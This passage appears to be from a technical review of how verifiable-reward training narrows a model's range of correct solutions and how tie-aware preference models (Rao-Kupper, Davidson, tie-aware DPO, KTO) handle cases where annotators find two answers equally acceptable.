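They compared the diversity of Qwen2.5-3B's answers before and after training this three-billion-parameter model with three RLVR algorithms on each kind of task. Diversity fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons, each averaged over five training runs. On the Python tasks, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the algorithms, Dr. GRPO, it could do so for as few as 22. They report the same pattern for models with about half a billion and one billion parameters.

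They also tested seven leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, without training them. On the first three of ModeBench's five difficulty levels, these models were right 99.1% of the time but had an average diversity of only 0.23. The most diverse model with fewer than two billion parameters had a diversity of 0.57 but answered only 27% of its prompts.

More attempts produced few additional solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct responses to each of 128 graph-colouring problems, but an average of only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On the Python tasks, it produced between one and four different solutions in about 500 attempts per problem, less than 2% of the solutions available. These results show that leading models can produce a narrow range of correct answers, but not that checker-based training caused this, because there is no measurement of the same models before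 that training.

Mathematics benchmarks show a similar narrowing. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares a Qwen-2.5-Instruct model before and after training with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm, on six problem sets. It counts only problems the model answered correctly at least twice in eight attempts. All three of its diversity measures fell on all six sets. One measure, Div-Eq, fell from 0.59 to 0.38 on the school-level problems of GSM8K, but only from 0.48 to 0.44 on the much harder OlympiadBench.

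Such diversity measures can give conflicting results. On the MATH-500 problems, a model trained with a rival method, R1-Zero-Div, scored higher than the original model on Div-Eq (0.99 versus 0.42) but lower on another measure, EAD (0.33 versus 0.48). Results are easier to interpret when a checker can identify the solution itself, as in ModeBench.

### Evidence from repeated attempts

Many studies use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) commonly raises accuracy on a single attempt, while pass@k over many attempts often stagnates or falls below that of the original model. This matters to anyone who generates many answers and keeps the best.

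But pass@k is only indirect evidence about the range of solutions. If a model is right with probability P on each attempt at a question, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − P)^k

Pass@k doesn't depend on how P is divided among correct answers. A model that stops giving B and always gives A still has a pass@k of 1. But average pass@k can fall if training raises P on questions the model already solved often and lowers it almost to zero on others.

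Even a direct count of solutions doesn't show at what stage the model lost one. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes between a model that never starts on a valid approach and one that starts but can't finish. A model that has only stopped choosing an approach might still complete it if given the first step, but one that can no longer carry it out would need more training.

The evidence from before and after training also comes mostly from small models. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes another way of preserving diversity, tests models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and acknowledges that its results may not hold at much larger scales. Most of its secondary comparisons used a single training run, so small differences could be due to chance.

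### Practising each solution equally

d'Aliberti and colleagues' remedy is to save one correct example of each solution that the model discovers during training. Their method, Re:Max, continues to train on what the model generates, but also regularly trains it to reproduce the saved examples, giving each solution equal weight.

This additional step uses maximum likelihood again, but without the demonstrator's frequencies. If the model has found A 90 times and B 10 times, it stores one example of each. Ignoring differences in length, the loss on the saved examples is lowest when A and B each have a probability of 0.5. The model keeps training on B even if it has stopped generating it.

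In the experiments, adding replay raised both accuracy and diversity across the five kinds of task and three model sizes. With the smallest model, it also beat eight other training methods on both measures, averaged over the five kinds of task. Replay trains on up to 16 saved examples each time a question comes up, so it requires more computation, but the model doesn't have to generate more answers.

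Replay can preserve only solutions the model has already found, and it needs a checker that can tell one solution from another. Both requirements are easier to meet for colouring a graph than for writing an essay. Without such a checker, developers can cover more solutions by combining answers from two models, since different models tend to settle on different ones. They can also make the model's choices more random, though this sometimes lowers accuracy.

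## Forced choices between two acceptable answers

A checker can accept every correct answer to a programming problem, but no such checker exists for a letter of condolence. For requests like this, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better. An annotator who finds both acceptable may still have to pick one, and the other is then recorded as worse.

### From choices to scores

Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to relate scores to choices, the Bradley-Terry formula:

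P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

The probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives A a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 2 gives 0.88. Developers fit the scores by maximum likelihood, with a loss of −log P(the annotator's choice) for each label. They then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model as it was before this training, called the reference model.

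Suppose A and B are equally acceptable and the annotator picks at random. The true probability of picking A is 0.5, so the gap between their scores should be 0. But a single label records only the winner, say A, and is identical to a label from an annotator who thought B was terrible. The loss on that label is 0.69 at a gap of 0, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so the fit keeps improving as the gap widens.

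Collecting more labels per pair helps, but slowly. With ten labels, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, which is 0 for a 5–5 split. But ten random picks split 5–5 only 25% of the time. They split 7–3 or more unevenly 34% of the time, which gives a gap of about 0.85 or more. If developers keep only the majority verdict, a 7–3 split is recorded simply as a win.

A reward model scores all answers with the same neural network, so random picks on similar pairs partly cancel out. They don't cancel out if indifferent annotators share a habit, such as picking the longer answer when they can't decide. The reward model then learns to give longer answers higher scores, although none of the annotators cared about length.

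### Indifference and disagreement

When ten annotators split 5–5 between answers A and B, they may all be indifferent, or five may firmly want A and five firmly want B. The Bradley-Terry gap is 0 in both cases, but the language model should act differently in each. If everyone is indifferent, it can give either answer. If they are divided, either answer disappoints half the users, so the model should ask what the user wants, adapt to each user, or look for a third answer that both groups accept.

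As with the repeated robot clips, asking the same annotators again would help, because only those with firm views would nearly always repeat their choice. Developers can also let annotators declare a tie or say how strong their preference is.

Two datasets with this extra information show that disagreement is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied MultiPref, in which four annotators compared each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, in which three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

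The researchers then read samples of the diverging pairs and noted likely causes. The table lists the most common ones, and a pair can have several causes.

| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

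Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but they inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers without asking the annotators, so the causes don't show how firm the preferences were. In one pair, answers of 356 and 53 words addressed whether gold or silver makes a better gift. Annotators could split over that pair because some strongly prefer short answers, but they could also split if they hardly cared which answer they chose. There is better evidence of firm opposition in the 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs where each answer had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

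Standard reward models did not detect these disagreements. Zhang and colleagues tested whether small gaps between Bradley-Terry models' scores could identify the pairs on which annotators disagreed. The gaps did slightly worse than chance, even when the training data included every annotator's label instead of the majority label.

Their alternative gives each answer a range of possible rewards, with a mean and a variance. Two rewards within 0.5 of each other count as a tie, and a difference of at least 1.5 counts as a strong preference. If the difference averages 0 and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts a tie 68% of the time and almost never a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 3 instead, it predicts a tie 13% of the time and a strong preference, one way or the other, 62% of the time. The model can therefore represent both kinds of 5–5 split.

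In tests, this model predicted individual choices about as well as Bradley-Terry and detected disagreement better. It would rank a strongly diverging pair as more divisive than another pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. That is better than chance, but not reliable enough for judging a single pair.

### Random label flips in simulated annotators

Developers also use language models as simulated annotators, but a single model tends to be more consistent than people. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore built 13 simulated annotators from different models and prompts to imitate differences between people. They then reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate one person's inconsistency.

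To measure variability, Dubois and colleagues compared single labels with the majority of three others from the same source. The average error was 0.35 for people, 0.10 for a single GPT-4 prompt, 0.26 for the pool of 13 and 0.43 for the pool with flips. Without flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). The flips lowered this agreement, but Dubois and colleagues added them to reproduce an effect seen with human labels, where optimising too hard against the reward model eventually makes a language model's answers worse. The effect appeared when they trained on the pool with flips, but not when they trained on the single GPT-4 prompt.

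The flips are a poor model of tolerance, though. If the simulated annotators would choose A with probability p, the flips change that probability to 0.25 + 0.5p. If they would always choose A, it wins 75% of the time after the flips, regardless of how good B is. A person would choose A nearly every time if B were much worse, and about half the time if B were just as good. The flips therefore add too much variation to easy choices and too little to close ones.

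The crowdworkers also had to choose one of the two answers, so the human data could not have shown how much of the variation came from finding both acceptable. A flip rate chosen to match that variation would combine careless mistakes, changes of mind and indifference in one number.

Training on the flipped labels also failed to improve the model. Human judges preferred its answers to those of a fixed comparison model 43% of the time, compared with 44% before this training. Training on the consistent GPT-4 labels instead raised the rate to 50%, and training on human labels raised it to 55%. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy simulator for comparing training methods, but not for training a model that people will use.

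Simulations of robot control had already distinguished a teacher's tolerance from a teacher's mistakes. *B-Pref* (2021) includes one kind of simulated teacher that can call two pieces of behaviour equally good and another that makes mistakes. As defined in *RIME* (2024), the first returns the label (0.5, 0.5) if the two total rewards differ by less than a threshold, δ, and the second flips its label with probability ε. For a (0.5, 0.5) label, the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible winners. It is 0.69 when the learner gives both behaviours the same score and 1.13 when the scores differ by 2, so training on a tie pulls the scores together.

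### Model judges on close pairs

Researchers also use language models as judges to compare finished systems, and recent models seldom declare a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined three datasets from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and found that 30–40% of the verdicts were draws. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 judged single-question Arena comparisons and called only 4.25% of them ties, even counting cases where both answers were poor. It picked the opposite winner from the human user 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that scores answers by the key facts they contain.

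Smaller models can instead declare too many ties. In the comparisons of written arguments used by *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), people declared ties 14–18% of the time. Mistral-7B did so up to 92% of the time with one kind of prompt, while larger models declared fewer ties.

Zhang and colleagues tested a model judge on pairs of answers for which they knew how much people agreed. On MultiPref, the judge picked a winner for 73% of pairs when people agreed, 74% when they disagreed, and 43% when most people had called the pair a tie. The judge therefore seems to respond somewhat to indifference, but not to disagreement.

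The judge's choices on diverging pairs also followed a pattern. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should have complied with a request or refused, the judge favoured the complying answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A developer who chose to have the model refuse whenever some users would object would consistently lose points for it.

But a judge that picks winners can detect differences that a tolerant one misses. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge that scored answers separately gave equal scores to 59.8% of pairs. When it compared the answers directly, it declared only 3.9% of the pairs tied. On 3,662 pairs where the separate scores were equal but the reference verdict had a winner, the direct comparison picked the right answer 78.5% of the time. Many of the apparent ties were therefore differences too small to show on a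 coarse scale. Because this test included only pairs with a known winner, it doesn't show what the judge would do when both answers are equally good.

Forced choices also make it harder to tell whether a judge is any good. Suppose raters must say whether a comment is toxic. In one group, 40% think it is, 40% think it isn't, and 20% find both answers reasonable but say "no" when they have to choose. In another group, 40% think it is toxic and 60% think it isn't. Both groups produce 40% "yes" and 60% "no", although 60% of the first group would accept "yes" and only 40% of the second would. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that forced choices can't in general reveal how many raters would accept each answer, even if raters make no mistakes. They suggest letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable.

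The researchers estimated the practical effect with toxicity ratings from an existing dataset and five model judges. Raters could select only one answer, so the researchers had to assume how many would have selected more. If 30% of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic", the usual method of counting agreement with the majority label selects a judge that makes the right filtering decision 55% of the time, while another of the five is right 84% of the time. If none would have accepted both, the usual method selects the best judge. The size of the problem therefore depends on how many raters would have accepted both answers.

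### Formulas that allow ties

Statisticians worked out how to include ties in the 1960s. The Rao-Kupper model assumes that a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold. Write s(A) = e^r(A) for the strength of A, and let θ, which is at least 1, set the threshold:

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + θ s(B))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) s(A) s(B) / [(s(A) + θ s(B)) × (s(B) + θ s(A))]

If the strengths are equal and θ = 2, a win, a loss and a tie each have probability 1/3. At θ = 1, ties have zero probability and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. If A is four times as strong as B and θ = 2, A wins with probability 2/3, B wins with probability 1/9, and they tie with probability 2/9.

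In this last example, A wins six times as often as B, although it is only four times as strong. The Davidson model, published in 1970, keeps the ratio of wins to losses equal to the ratio of strengths:

P(A wins) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B) + 2ν√(s(A) s(B)))

P(tie) = 2ν√(s(A) s(B)) / (s(A) + s(B) + 2ν√(s(A) s(B)))

Here ν controls how common ties are. With equal strengths, ν = 0.5 again gives three outcomes of 1/3 each.

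Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, used the Rao-Kupper model to work out what happens if annotators have no tie option and pick at random instead. In the example, half the ties go to A, so A wins 7/9 of the time, or 3.5 times as often as B. A Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data would therefore estimate the ratio of strengths as 3.5 instead of 4, or as about 3 if θ were 3. The forced choices make A's advantage look smaller than it is, but never reverse it.

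Random tie-breaking does limited harm when labels are plentiful, but with only one label per pair it can create a large gap between two answers that should score the same. Liu and colleagues got better results from fine-tuning with the tie model than with Bradley-Terry, but the tie labels came from language models. They say they lacked the data and budget for a test with human labels.

### Training directly on near-ties

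Direct Preference Optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It calculates an answer's score from how much more probable the answer has become than under the reference model:

score = β × log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer))

DPO puts the difference between two such scores into the Bradley-Terry formula, so it needs a winner for each pair. Developers often discard close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) cites Llama 3 as an example. This avoids false winners, but it can waste a lot of data. Ties make up 29.4% of one collection of Chatbot Arena conversations, according to *TODO* (2024), which also proposes training on ties.

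Chen and colleagues tested DPO on two translation tasks and one summarisation task, replacing the Bradley-Terry formula with either the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson formula. Training widens the gap between the two answers' scores when a pair has a winner and pushes the gap toward 0 when the pair is a tie. In the translation tasks, the best and worst of 32 translations by an automatic quality score formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest quality scores formed a near-tie. Ordinary DPO had to treat the slightly higher-scoring translation in a near-tie as the winner.

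The table shows how well the models classified new pairs from one Chinese-to-English test set, using the Rao-Kupper formula and the β that worked best.

| Training | Clear pairs classified correctly | Near-ties classified correctly | Standard deviation of the score gap on near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear pairs and near-ties | 72% | 62% | 4.8 |
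| Rao-Kupper version, clear pairs and near-ties | 75% | 72% | 1.3 |

Discarding ties left the model with extreme preferences between almost equal translations, since a gap of 13 amounts to near certainty. Including them as wins and losses reduced those gaps but lowered the quality of the translations and summaries. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson versions avoided this loss, doing about as well as DPO on clear pairs alone while staying closer to the reference model. Their main advantage was therefore in recognising nearly equal answers, though they recognised fewer clear preferences and, again, no person had declared any of the ties.

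In DPO, a gap of 0 also keeps two tied answers at the probability ratio the reference model gave them, rather than making them equally likely. If supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations has made A nine times as probable as B, a tie label trains the model to keep that ratio.

*Reward Lightning* (2026) applies the Rao-Kupper formula to a reward model for generated video, with θ = 5, so two equally good videos tie with probability 2/3. The paper reports that plain Bradley-Terry often leaves sizeable gaps between the rewards of tied videos, and that the Rao-Kupper version brings these gaps close to 0 while keeping large gaps when one video is clearly better.

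### Separate labels for each answer

A tie can mean that both answers are good or that both are bad. Labelling each answer acceptable or unacceptable avoids this ambiguity and doesn't require a winner. *KTO* (2024) presents a method for training on such labels. *SLIME* (2026) restates its loss for one answer:

acceptable: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z₀)))

unacceptable: λ_U × σ(β(r − z₀))

Here r measures how much more probable the answer is than under the reference model, z₀ is a baseline, and σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) = 0.5. The weights λ_D and λ_U compensate if one kind of label is much rarer than the other. If an annotator accepts both A and B, training raises the score of each, and neither label counts as evidence against the other answer.

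Labels on single answers are cheaper and faster to collect than comparisons, and KTO matched or beat DPO in tests that split preference pairs into separate labels. But splitting a pair labels the winner acceptable and the loser unacceptable, even if the loser was nearly as good, so these tests don't show how well KTO works when annotators approve both answers.

KTO also tends to ignore examples that are hard to fit. This helps if they are mistakes, but some may be unusual good answers. When annotators contradict each other, KTO with equal weights favours the majority's answer. That is suitable when the contradictions are careless errors, but not when two groups of annotators really disagree. If A and B are both acceptable but A is clearly better, the labels don't record the difference.

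### Whether annotators overuse "tie"

A common objection to a tie option is that people will use it to avoid difficult decisions. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) found that forced choices produced better judgements than choices with a tie option, though both were better than grading items separately. The judges also had different thresholds for a tie. Their agreement on whether a pair was tied was only 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with about 0.25 when the researchers merged "tie" with one of the two preferences.

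Individual habits vary just as much among the annotators in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), who compared items for aesthetic quality. Their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the group's ranking. The paper suggests that too many ties hide real differences in quality. That may be right, but annotators who correctly declare a tie also appear to disagree, because a ranking puts one item above another even when the two are equally good. Similarly, a teacher who accepts several behaviours scores lower when judged against a single reference policy.

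In a simulation in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), observers declared no preference when a difference was below a threshold, and the analysis counted each tie as half a vote for each side. This made the estimates more precise but made real differences look smaller than they were. The Rao-Kupper model is designed to avoid this by accounting for the threshold when estimating strengths, but a single threshold parameter, θ, can't describe annotators whose thresholds vary widely.

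A user may be right that two answers to an easy question are equally good without knowing anything about which model is better, but Arena ratings usually treat a draw as evidence that the two models are equally capable. Tang, Zhang and colleagues found that ignoring draws when updating the ratings improved predictions of later results by 0.5–3% in relative terms, even though those results included draws. Draws were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, and their likelihood depended little on how close the models' ratings were.

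By contrast, *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that ties are more common between closely matched models, with a median rate of 21.1%, compared with 11.4% for all the model pairs it analysed. It measures closeness by how often each model wins when there is a winner, while Tang, Zhang and colleagues use ratings. This difference may explain part of the conflict between the two findings.

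Developers can use both a tie option and a forced choice. In Liu and colleagues' model of how forced-choice data arise, annotators first judge whether a pair is tied and, if it is, then pick a winner. If developers recorded both answers, they could train on the ties as ties and still check whether the second choices predict anything. The annotators were probably indifferent if those choices are no more consistent than coin tosses, whereas choices that reliably favour one answer show a preference that was too weak for them to report at first. The extra question takes time, but only for pairs that someone has called a tie.
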